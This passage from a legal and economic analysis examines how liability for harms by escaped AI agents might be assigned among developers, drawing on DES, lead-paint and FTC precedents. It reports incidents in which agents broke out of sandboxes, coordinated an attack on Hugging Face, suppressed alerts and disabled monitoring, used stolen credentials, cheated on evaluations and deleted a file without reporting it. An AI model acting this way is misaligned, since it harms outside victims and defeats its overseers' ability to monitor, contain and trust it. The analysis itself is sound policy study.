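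| Makers not in court | 25% | $0 | $0 | About $250 million |

Each woman recovers $750,000 and bears the remaining $250,000. In any one case, even Company A probably did not make the pills, and Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that the rule would make companies pay for injuries they probably had not caused. But across all the cases, each company pays for roughly the harm its own pills did.

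The New York Court of Appeals went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1989). California's litigants had spent years arguing about how to measure market shares, and New York had nearly 500 similar cases pending, so the court chose a single national market. It based each company's liability on the risk that company had created for the public as a whole. A company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy therefore had to pay its share even if it could prove that a particular woman had taken another company's pills. The court thought it would be a windfall for a company to escape liability because its pills happened to have a distinctive shape.

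*Causation and Forseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997), a survey of the economics of causation, explains the distinction behind this decision. An act can be a cause because the harm would not have happened without it, or because it made the harm more likely. Courts usually require the first. New York accepted the second but stressed that DES was an unusual case. The highest courts of Missouri and Iowa refused any remedy to victims in the same position.

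### Market shares and careful firms

Dividing damages by market share makes sense for DES because every company's pills were equally dangerous. It works much less well when one firm can make its product safer than its competitors' products.

Suppose five developers of equal size all go without the $100 million safeguard in the running example. Each causes $200 million of expected harm a year, for a total of $1 billion, and each expects to pay a fifth of the total. If one developer buys the safeguard, the total falls by $150 million, but that developer's own payment falls by only $30 million. That is less than the safeguard costs, so none of the developers will buy it.

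Wisconsin's supreme court divided DES damages by the risk each company had created, and the same approach would solve this problem. A developer with the safeguard has a 1% chance of causing the accident and each of its four competitors has a 4% chance, so it creates one-seventeenth of the risk. Its share of the remaining $850 million is $50 million. It saves the full $150 million, so it buys the safeguard. But the court would have to estimate how much safer the safeguard had made the developer's agents, which is also the hardest question in a negligence trial. New York's judges rejected the Wisconsin approach because they didn't want juries to assess scores of companies in hundreds of cases, though the work would be less daunting with five developers.

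### Three companies and a $1.15 billion fund

A government that sues over a public nuisance can avoid matching firms with individual victims. In the California lead-paint case, the ten cities and counties that sued did not have to show whose paint was on which wall. Many companies had sold lead paint, and some landlords had let it decay, but the trial court ordered only ConAgra, NL Industries and Sherwin-Williams to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for making homes safe.

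According to Justia's *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Co* (2017), the appeals court upheld much of the decision but found too little evidence that the companies had caused the hazard in homes built after 1950. It also held that a hazard can be a public nuisance even if no statute or regulation has banned it. The California Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal, according to a later update to EDF's *Historic court decision on lead-based paint in California court of appeals* (2017). The trial court then cut the fund to $409 million, and in 2019 the companies settled for $305 million, about a quarter of the fund's original size.

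The governments' lawyers defended the result in their *Brief in Opposition* (2018) to the US Supreme Court, arguing that each company's sales and misleading promotion had been a "substantial factor" in creating the hazard and that the companies had offered no factual basis for dividing the liability. As in the hunters' case, the wrongdoers bore the burden of separating their shares of responsibility, and market shares did not limit what each company owed.

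The case is the closest precedent for making AI developers pay for a hazard they share. It also shows how long such litigation can take, since the settlement came nineteen years after the first suit was filed in 2000. The judge did not hold the whole industry liable, and he cleared two other companies.

### A charge on everyone's pollution

Regulators can face the same problem. Fertilizer from many farms runs into one lake, and an inspector can measure the pollution in the lake but not how much came from each farm. In 1988 the economist Kathleen Segerson proposed charging every farm for the pollution in the whole lake. In a simple version of her scheme, each farm pays

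*d* × (*X* − *T*),

where *X* is total pollution, *T* is the target, and *d* is the harm that one more ton does. If pollution falls below the target, the charge becomes negative and each farm receives a payment. Her full version could also add a fixed penalty whenever pollution exceeded the target.

Suppose five farms share a lake, each ton of pollution does $1,000 of harm, and the total is 110 tons against a target of 100. The 10 tons above the target do $10,000 of harm. Each farm pays that full amount, so the regulator collects $50,000, five times the harm above the target.

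This overcharging is deliberate. A farmer who can prevent a ton of pollution for $600 will do so, because his own charge falls by $1,000. If the regulator split the $10,000 equally among the farms instead, preventing a ton would save him only $200, and he would do nothing.

The scheme has a weakness if the farmers cooperate. Together they gain $5,000 for each ton they prevent, so once pollution is below the target, they may spend up to $5,000 to prevent $1,000 of harm. In laboratory experiments where volunteers played polluters for real money, Christian Vossler, Segerson and colleagues found in 2006 that groups whose members could talk beforehand tended to cut pollution well below the target and collect the payments.

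Other experiments suggest that the design of the charge matters a good deal. John Spraggon reported in 2002 that charges of this kind could bring a group's total close to the target, although some members still polluted too much while others cut too far. François Cochard and colleagues (2005) studied polluters who also harmed one another. A charge without payments worked very well, but the version with payments left people worse off than no policy, so dropping the payments looks wise.

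Governments have rarely tried anything similar. Florida came close in the 1990s, when it tied tax credits for farms near the Everglades to how much phosphorus levels fell across the whole farming area.

For AI, the target could be $250 million a year, the harm the five developers together would be expected to cause if all of them had the safeguard. Each developer would owe $4.75 billion in a year with one $5 billion accident and receive $250 million from the government in a year without one. These sums would average out to zero for careful developers. A developer that left out the safeguard would expect to lose $150 million a year, so it would buy the safeguard.

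But it is hard to imagine a legislature paying AI companies $250 million each for an uneventful year. Without those payments, each careful developer would expect to owe nearly $240 million a year, about four-fifths of it for its competitors' accidents. Ben-Shahar describes Shavell's result that making a firm pay for harm it could not have prevented does not lead it to take too much care, but the cost may drive it out of a useful business.

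The charge also works only if officials can measure the total harm. They can usually do this for a polluted lake, even when they can't tell who polluted it. The total harm from AI break-ins is often harder to measure because victims may not notice them, although investigators can often trace the ones they find.

### Suing five developers at once

Four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on November 12 under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). They want an injunction, not damages, so nobody has to trace a loss to one developer or divide it among five. Each developer would answer for its own conduct, so this is not industry-wide liability in the strict sense, but an injunction would in practice stop much of the industry.

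According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits consider five practices unlawful, including using AI systems to improve themselves and developing AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence. They want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

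The nonprofits rely heavily on the developers' own warnings. They quote Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", and Elon Musk, who compared developing it to "summoning the demon". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. A Google DeepMind paper warned that human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and might do harm that would "permanently destroy humanity".

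These statements make it hard for the developers to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger. They could also help prove actual knowledge, if a court required it as in the lead-paint case. They are weaker evidence that the developers are breaking the law, because an executive can believe both that AI may end in disaster and that his company makes disaster less likely. Anthropic has long justified its work in roughly this way. The statements also vary in strength, and Mark Zuckerberg's remark that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns" admits little.

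To sue under the UCL, the nonprofits must first show that they lost money or property, as private plaintiffs have had to do since 2004. They rely on the resources they diverted from other work. Their argument is helped by a 2023 decision in which the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna after the association's staff had spent time responding to one of Aetna's policies. Time spent preparing this lawsuit would not count.

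They also need to show that the practices are unlawful or unfair. No California statute bans training frontier models, and the developers will probably argue that the legislature chose to regulate this work in SB 53 rather than prohibit it. California's courts won't use the UCL to forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted. But the legislature doesn't permit a practice merely by failing to ban it, and SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws in place.

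The size of the requested order is probably the biggest obstacle. California judges can decline UCL cases that would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy, and whether to halt frontier AI is clearly one. A judge would have to decide how long the freeze should last, what would end it and which models it covers. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) describes the target as advanced systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks", but a judge would still have to identify those systems. A freeze would also leave out developers that the nonprofits have not sued, including those in China. California's request that one company change how it tests its agents is much easier for a court to supervise.

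### When nobody can tell whose agent acted

The rules for hunters and drug makers help victims who cannot identify who harmed them, but the AI developer responsible for a harm can often be identified. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents attacked Hugging Face, and investigators traced a false murder tip sent to the Philadelphia police to an Anthropic model. In cases like these, a court has little reason to make other developers share the damages. Weinstein's blasting-cap opinion also covered a second group of children, who alleged they knew which company had made each cap. He indicated that when the maker is known, a common industry practice may not be enough to make the companies jointly liable.

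Still, a victim could fail to identify the company responsible. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and California alleges that they used stolen credentials. If an agent did both, the victim's evidence might point to the wrong company, and the developer might have no evidence of what happened.

Models that anyone can download create a different difficulty, because an investigator might recognize the model but not find out who ran it, and there could be thousands of suspects. Suing five large developers would then be unfair, since the culprit might well be someone else. The drug companies raised this difficulty in *Sindell*, and here there may be no sales records from which to calculate anyone's share.

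Agents from two developers might both contribute to a harm, for example if one published a stolen password and the other used it to destroy a database. That case doesn't need a new doctrine, because courts have long held each wrongdoer liable for the whole of an indivisible harm that several caused together.

The hunters' rule seems most useful when the developers hold the evidence. As the New York Court of Appeals explained, without a shift in the burden of proof both defendants can stay silent and the victim recovers nothing. Suppose the hospital's logs are gone, but each developer has records of where its agents went. If four of the five developers produce complete records that clear them, the hospital has identified the fifth by elimination. The rule would give every developer a reason to keep logs that its agents can't erase. New York's DES rule would not provide that reason, because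 a company had to pay its share even if it could prove that its product had not caused the injury.

Worse, the blasting-cap theory could discourage companies from cooperating on safety, because it depends on joint control and cooperation is evidence of that control. Several leading developers already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety. Weinstein wrote that joint liability should not be seen as a punishment for setting up such institutions, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a developer to stay out of them. Cooperation already carries an antitrust risk as well. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports on a case in which AI users claim that four leading developers broke competition law by publicly agreeing to slow down.

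### Making careful firms pay for careless ones

The main objection to collective responsibility is that it punishes firms that did nothing wrong. How much force this has depends on the rule.

| Rule | Must the firm have done wrong? | Can it escape by proving that it did not cause the harm? | Most it can owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunters | Yes | Yes | The whole loss |
| Blasting caps | Yes | Yes | The whole loss |
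| DES in California | Yes | Yes | Its market share |
| DES in New York | Yes | No | Its national market share |
| Lead paint | Yes, knowingly | Yes | The whole fund |
| Segerson's charge | No | No | All harm above the target |

In principle, a developer that took reasonable care has a complete defense under every rule the courts devised. The rules mostly spread losses among wrongdoers, and a careless developer has little ground to object that its own carelessness may have caused no harm. But courts make mistakes. If they wrongly blame careful developers one time in five, as in the earlier examples, a careful developer runs that risk whenever anyone's agent causes an untraceable accident. It would have to defend its sandbox in court much more often than if it were liable only for its own accidents.

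Segerson's charge makes careful firms pay for careless ones. If one of the five developers leaves out the safeguard, each of the other four expects to lose another $150 million a year. Her supporters can reply that this gives the four a strong reason to pressure the fifth, as nuclear operators pressure one another, but competing AI developers would find that harder. A charge on the group is therefore hard to justify when officials can identify who caused most of the harm.

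The objection also applies strongly to the nonprofits' proposed freeze. The incidents that Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs list at the start of their complaint involved OpenAI and Anthropic, yet the order would also stop Google, Meta and SpaceX. The nonprofits would answer that no developer can reliably control its systems, so there are no careful developers to protect. The objection largely fails if that is true of all five. But if only some lack reliable control, a fairer order would let each developer resume work once it had shown that its agents could not escape, so that the most careful ones would lose the least time.

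## Whether the law lets a regulator single out one firm

American law gives officials wide freedom to act against one firm even when its competitors may be doing the same thing, and firms have complained about this for decades. Tait (1960), in *Equitable Treatment of Competitors*, called "Why pick on me?" a common question at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where he was a commissioner. He answered that the agency had neither the money nor the staff to pursue every competitor at once.

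### Orders against one competitor

The US Supreme Court settled the main legal point in *Moog Industries, Inc. v. FTC* (1958). The FTC had ordered two makers of car parts to stop charging competing customers different prices. Moog asked an appeals court to delay the order against it, saying it would lose money while its competitors kept pricing as they liked. The court refused. The other firm, C. E. Niehoff & Co., told the FTC that the order would put it out of business, and a different appeals court postponed the order against it.

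The Supreme Court sided with the FTC in both cases. It reasoned that the agency is better placed than a judge to decide whether a practice is common in an industry and how to spend its limited budget. A firm that wants a delay has to ask the agency first, which Moog had not done. A court may overturn the agency's decision only for a "patent abuse of discretion".

A few years later, a more sympathetic firm, Universal-Rundle, tested that limit. It made plumbing fixtures and took about 10% off orders that filled a truck. In 1957 a large Philadelphia dealer paid $23,251 for four truckloads that would have cost $25,796 at the ordinary wholesale price. Some competing dealers couldn't afford to buy by the truckload, so the FTC found the discount illegal and in 1964 ordered Universal-Rundle to stop discriminating between competing customers.

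A month later Universal-Rundle asked the FTC to suspend the order and investigate the whole industry. Its evidence suggested that six competitors gave bigger truckload discounts, averaging 13% to 18%. The company held 5.75% of the market, compared with 32% for the largest manufacturer. It had lost money for three years while its main competitors made profits.

In 1965 the Seventh Circuit, the same appeals court that had protected Niehoff, ruled for Universal-Rundle. The judges thought it obviously unjust to single out one of the smallest manufacturers, which also gave the smallest discounts. The industry had only a few firms, so the FTC could have brought the others into the case. If it punished Universal-Rundle alone, the judges wrote, "the giants in the field would be the real benefactors".

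The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *FTC v. Universal-Rundle Corp* (1967). A truckload discount was illegal only if it hurt smaller customers who competed with the favored ones, and Universal-Rundle had not shown that its competitors' discounts did so. The Court also dismissed the company's forecast of lost sales as speculation. It added that the FTC would not necessarily have to postpone enforcement even if the company proved that every competitor was breaking the law in the same way. But the Court said the FTC may not "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry".

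OpenAI's argument has the same gap as Universal-Rundle's. Other developers have also lost control of agents, but that does not prove that they were careless or misled the public, just as other manufacturers' truckload discounts did not prove that they were breaking the law. The Seventh Circuit's concern about sacrificing a small firm to larger competitors doesn't apply to OpenAI either. An order to improve its sandbox is unlikely to destroy the company, though a long ban on developing new models, of the kind Florida wants, would come closer to the limit that the Supreme Court set.

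Regulators can also treat competitors alike without trying a separate case against each. Tait described how three watchmakers, Bulova, Gruen and Elgin, accepted orders that the FTC issued at the same time. Four razor makers agreed to orders provided that none took effect until the FTC had issued all of them. When sellers of reprocessed oil disputed whether they had to label it as used, the FTC tried one case, and five other sellers agreed in advance to accept the result.

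California could offer AI developers similar terms, but it would first need grounds to accuse the other developers, and they would have to cooperate. Tait thought a firm should not complain of unequal treatment unless it had done its best to help the agency stop the same practice by other firms. Universal-Rundle gave the FTC no information about its competitors until it had lost.

### Making policy through one case

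OpenAI could also object that California is inventing a safety standard for the whole industry and applying it to one company after the event. Federal agencies have often faced this objection, and the Supreme Court has mostly rejected it.

The leading case is *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947). The managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred stock while they were negotiating its reorganization with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). No rule forbade this, and the SEC did not accuse them of fraud. But it refused to let them exchange the stock for shares in the new company, and made them give it up for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The Court upheld the decision. It held that the choice between making a general rule and deciding a single case is mainly the agency's, because an agency can't foresee every problem and may need experience before it can write a sensible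 rule. That reasoning suits a technology as new as AI agents. The Court also held that the harm of applying a new standard to past conduct must be weighed against the harm of letting the conduct stand.

In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace* (1974), the Supreme Court held that an agency could announce a new principle in a single case. The National Labor Relations Board had decided that a company's purchasing staff could join a union, although its earlier decisions pointed the other way. An appeals court told the Board to make a general rule if it wanted to change its policy. The Supreme Court disagreed, though it ruled against the Board on another point. The justices noted that the Board was not imposing fines or damages, and that the company had not relied on the old policy in a way that would make the change unfair. California is asking for penalties as well as an injunction, so a judge who followed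 *Bell Aerospace* might be readier to order OpenAI to improve its sandboxes than to penalize it under a standard that nobody had announced.

*Ford Motor Co. v. FTC* (1981) is the best precedent for a company in OpenAI's position. Francis Ford, a car dealership in Oregon, repossessed cars from customers who fell behind on their payments. It credited each customer with the car's wholesale value, minus some of its own overheads, then sold the car at the retail price and kept the difference. The FTC ordered it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside because most dealers seemed to do the same. The judges held that the FTC should make a general rule if it wanted to change a practice across an industry.

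The decision is hard to square with *Bell Aerospace*, and it has had little influence. The FTC was already working on a rule about credit practices when it pursued Francis Ford, and in 1984 the Ninth Circuit explained that it had objected to the agency getting around that unfinished rule. Even read generously, the decision would help OpenAI only against the charge that its testing was unsafe, not against the charge of deception, because a company doesn't need a new rule to know that its public statements must be true.

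### Fair notice and clear orders

Constitutional due process requires the government to give people fair notice of what the law forbids before punishing them. The FTC's data-security cases most closely resemble the dispute over AI sandboxes, because the agency enforced a broadly worded statute against companies that failed to keep intruders out.

Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's computers three times in 2008 and 2009. They stole payment details for more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued Wyndham in federal court for unfair and deceptive practices. Wyndham replied that no regulation had specified which security measures it needed.

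In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected that defense. Because the FTC had gone to court instead of issuing its own order, Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant, not to a detailed list of precautions. The statute required weighing the likelihood and size of the harm against the cost of better security, which is close to Hand's test. The judges thought Wyndham should have realized that a court might find its security inadequate, especially after the second attack. The FTC alleged that the company had used no firewalls at critical points and had stored card details in readable text. The agency had also published a guide to data security in 2007 and brought similar cases against other companies.

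California's unfairness claim is similar, and the weeks of warning signs that the state alleges would have the same role in its argument as the first two attacks on Wyndham. OpenAI has a better argument than Wyndham that it lacked notice, since it had no guide to building sandboxes and there was no line of earlier cases against AI developers. But it can hardly say that it lacked notice of its own public promises about containment.

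An employee of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, installed a file-sharing program on an office computer, which exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC found against LabMD and ordered it to set up a "reasonably designed" security program. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Georgia and two neighboring states, assumed that LabMD had been careless but threw out the order because it required the company to overhaul its security without specifying what it had to do or stop doing. If the FTC had later accused LabMD of disobeying, a judge would have had to choose between two experts' opinions of what was reasonable.

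The decision is a warning to California, whose requests Vinyas found underspecified. A judge could enforce an order to disconnect test machines from the internet, or to investigate every sign of an escape within a day. But if the order required "adequate safeguards", the parties would still have to argue about how much care is enough at the first hearing on whether OpenAI had complied.

### Proving selective enforcement

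A defendant can also claim that the government chose it for an improper reason, but such claims rarely succeed. The Supreme Court held in 1962 that some deliberate selectivity in enforcement does not in itself violate the Constitution. A defendant normally has to prove that the government left similar offenders alone and that it singled out the defendant because of something like race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Court made even the first of these difficult to prove. Before defendants could see prosecutors' files, they had to produce some evidence that the government could have prosecuted similar people of another race and had not.

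*Wayte v. United States* (1985) is the nearest match to OpenAI's situation. Hundreds of thousands of young men had failed to register for the draft, and the government at first prosecuted only those who had reported themselves or been reported by others. David Wayte, who had written to officials to announce his refusal, argued that the government was punishing him for speaking out. The Court upheld the policy, partly because the letters gave prosecutors strong evidence and saved them from having to search for offenders. By the same reasoning, California may start with the developer that has publicly admitted an attack.

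A company can bring a "class of one" claim without showing prejudice against a group. It must show that officials deliberately treated it differently from others in the same position without a rational basis. But in 2008 the Supreme Court gave the example of a police officer who can't stop every speeding driver on a highway. A driver who gets a ticket has no claim just because the others didn't. California has several rational grounds for starting with OpenAI, including a known victim and the company's own admissions.

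California's courts have a similar rule. In a 1975 case about the prosecution of farm-union members, the state's supreme court required defendants to show that officials had singled them out on an improper basis, but was more willing to let them see the prosecutors' records. OpenAI would have a real claim if such records showed that the state had sued to punish it for its political views or lobbying. The company's spokesman did not allege this in his statement to the Associated Press, as Boone quotes it.

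### Why common practice is no defense

OpenAI could also use evidence about its competitors to argue that it took as much care as anyone in the industry. The classic answer comes from *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Judge Hand decided fifteen years before the case of the sunken flour barge. Two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a storm sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed weather reports that had led other tug masters to take shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios.

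Hand held the tugs liable. A radio cost little, and he thought that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He wrote that courts must in the end decide what care the law requires. If they deferred to custom, firms could lower the standard by all being careless.

Custom still counts as evidence, because a precaution that no competitor uses may be impractical or too expensive. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors may consider what others do, but it does not settle what was reasonable. In a September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic described running models without their cyber safeguards as standard in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI can cite that to defend removing its models' protections. But if other developers watch such tests around the clock, the comparison would count against OpenAI, as the tugs that took shelter counted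 against the *T.J. Hooper*.

### Which rules bind a state attorney general

Most of the famous cases concern federal agencies that can issue their own orders or make rules. The California Attorney General has no general power to make rules for AI developers, and he has instead asked a judge in San Francisco Superior Court to issue an order. *Ford* would be an odd reason to dismiss his suit, because the Ninth Circuit told the FTC to make a rule, which he can't do.

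| Rule | An FTC order against OpenAI | California's lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| The agency decides whether to wait for competitors (*Moog*, *Universal-Rundle*) | Binds the courts | Analogy only |
| The agency may make policy through one case (*Chenery*, *Bell Aerospace*) | Binds the courts | Analogy only |
| An industry-wide practice calls for a general rule (*Ford*) | Binding in the western states, but narrow | Analogy only |
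| Fair notice | Binding | Binding, though *Wyndham* is only persuasive |
| Orders must be specific (*LabMD*) | Binding in the Eleventh Circuit, persuasive elsewhere | Persuasive, and injunctions under California law must also be clear |
| No selection on an improper ground | Binding | Binding |
| Common practice is evidence but no defense (*The T.J. Hooper*) | Analogy only | California's rule for negligence, which the state has not pleaded |

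The difference slightly improves OpenAI's chances on remedies. Under *Moog*, judges must defer to the FTC's expertise, but a California judge who grants an injunction must set its terms herself and may consider how it would affect OpenAI's competitive position. She could, for instance, delay an expensive requirement or limit it to the most dangerous tests. The state still has an advantage if it asks for an injunction before trial. In 1983 the California Supreme Court held that when a statute provides for an injunction and the government will probably win, judges should presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

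The FTC cases would apply directly if the FTC finished its current investigation and issued an order against OpenAI alone. OpenAI would then have to ask the FTC to delay the order until it had also acted against Anthropic and the other firms. If the FTC refused, OpenAI would probably lose in court.

### How evenly developers share the hazard

California could legally sue OpenAI alone even if every developer were equally dangerous. Whether that would be fair depends more on the facts, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed enough for even a rough comparison.

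Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's setup had left them connected. In the worst case, a model published harmful software that outsiders installed, and used what it learned to get into a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real.

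The OpenAI attack was larger and better organized. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reports that on July 19, days after the attack ended, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems in two separate incidents.

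| | OpenAI's Hugging Face attack | Anthropic's four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| How the agents got online | Exploited an unknown flaw in the sandbox | Used a connection left open by mistake |
| Scale | About 700 agents in one attack | Seven test runs, with one agent in each |
| Coordination between agents | Extensive | None found |
| Who first noticed | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a search of past tests |

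OpenAI's record is clearly worse in scale, but it is less clear which company took less care. Leaving an internet connection open is a more elementary mistake than missing an unknown software flaw, and checking for one takes little effort, so the omission is harder to excuse under Hand's test. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the partner had isolated the tests as intended. But OpenAI seems to have had more warning. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's admission that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer, and it did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

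Neither company noticed its incidents quickly. One of Anthropic's dated from January, but the company found it only in August, after its first search had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no others as serious. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept saying that they were in a simulation, but by September it thought it had given those statements too much weight.

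Both companies have also disclosed less serious behavior. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website or got around restrictions to reach paywalled data. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged that they had done minimal harm.

Counting incidents is a poor way to compare the companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew 21 cases from Anthropic's published reports on its models and only three from an OpenAI blog post. On that list, Anthropic looks seven times as dangerous. By November, California was accusing OpenAI of more than 80 losses of control. Much of the reversal must come from who was disclosing or investigating at the time. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents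 that companies did not report or catch. In September, after Reuters had reported on an incident that OpenAI had not discussed publicly, the company conceded that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand", according to CTech.

### What cheating tests measure

Outside tests avoid the problem of disclosure because the tester treats every model alike. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with strict rules and checks whether they follow the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often. AISI infers that training has a large effect on cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models came from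 OpenAI and Anthropic, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its attempts.

In a later test by the institute, agents from both companies took unauthorized actions online (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*). *Los agentes de OpenAI y Anthropic ya mintieron en una prueba* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's model and two by OpenAI's. This is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI's models are unusually likely to act without authorization, although a few runs with many such actions could account for most of the difference.

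The widest comparison comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often 20 models, acting as agents, cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

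| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

On this measure, developers don't share the hazard evenly, and the company that California sued has the best score. Small gaps mean little because the estimates are imprecise. For another Anthropic model, which scored 4.1%, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Chance can't explain the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, but Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a single rate for each developer makes little sense. Faisal notes that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

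OpenAI could cite its score to show that its models have become better behaved, but the score is weak evidence of how they behaved in July. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models without their usual protections. A model's behavior also depends on the situation. When Anthropic recreated its worst incident in a simulation, Claude Opus 5 took seriously harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, about twice its cheating rate in Gray Swan's test of ordinary tasks.

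More basically, a cheating rate measures what a model tries to do, whereas California's case is largely about whether OpenAI could stop the model. In one of AISI's exercises, a setup error had made the task impossible, and the model tried to break into AISI's own systems from an outside service. The attempt failed because AISI had built those systems securely.

The number of escapes a developer should expect is roughly

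number of test runs × cheating rate × share of cheating runs that end in an escape.

Suppose two developers have the best and worst rates in Gray Swan's table. The other figures are invented.

| Per year | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Cheating rate | 0.8% | 62.8% |
| Runs with cheating | 8,000 | 62,800 |
| Share of those that end in an escape | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
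| Expected escapes | 8 | 0.6 |

Developer A's models cheat far less often than Developer B's, but Developer A should expect about thirteen times as many escapes because it runs more tests in a weaker sandbox. The cheating rate still matters, because Developer B should expect about 63 escapes a year if it used Developer A's sandbox. A developer whose models often cheat therefore has to spend more on containment to be equally careful.

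The formula also treats each run as independent. In July, agents learned from one another and hundreds joined the same attack, so one weakness in the sandbox let far more of them escape than testing agents individually would have predicted.

A fair comparison of OpenAI's escapes with its competitors' would therefore need the number and type of tests each developer ran. Anthropic has published part of this information by reporting how many records it searched. California could demand OpenAI's figures in its lawsuit but would need separate subpoenas for Google's, Meta's and SpaceX's.

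## What it costs to prove negligence, and how to cut the cost

Even an accuser who had every developer's test figures would have to show that a particular developer took too little care. *Proof cost* is the money, time and expertise this takes. If it is high, few careless firms have to pay damages, and the threat of a suit deters much less. Lawmakers can lower it, but most ways of doing so also make it easier to blame careful firms.

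### Where the money goes

An accuser first has to find the incident. A pedestrian knows at once that a car has hit her, but the owner of a computer network may see only a login with valid credentials. Even developers sometimes miss what their own agents do. OpenAI learned of the July attack from its victim, and Anthropic took about seven months to find one of its incidents.

The accuser also needs records, and the developer holds most of them. Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* that courts treat the log of an agent's steps as the main evidence, because it can show where the agent departed from its authorized task. That works only if the log is complete and the victim can get it. Hundreds of agents working for two days produce far more text than a legal team can read, and some of it will contain trade secrets or security details that the developer has a fair reason to protect. OpenAI's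 alleged response to California's subpoena suggests that even a state may have to sue to see the rest of the records.

The standard of care is probably the hardest part for frontier AI. A court can ask other doctors what a careful doctor does, but only a few companies train frontier models, and they publish little about their sandboxes. A sandbox that was adequate for last year's model also may not contain this year's. Yao adds that a developer can't predict which path an agent will take to its goal, so it is difficult to argue that the developer should have foreseen a particular harm. Other scholars reply that failures of this general kind are foreseeable even when the details are not. Yao accepts that this may establish a duty of care, but not that it settles how a court should divide the blame between a developer and a user. That question doesn't arise in the July attack, because no outside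 user was involved. California's AB 316 also prevents a defendant from escaping liability merely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

A court can ask what other precaution the firm could have taken, then apply Hand's test to that precaution alone, as Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain in a survey of liability rules. The accuser therefore doesn't have to describe the ideal sandbox, which makes negligence fairly cheap to prove in some AI cases. For example, any competent engineer can testify that someone should have followed up reports of escaped agents. But a claim that the developer should have built the sandbox differently needs experts who know how such systems work, and many of them work for the developers.

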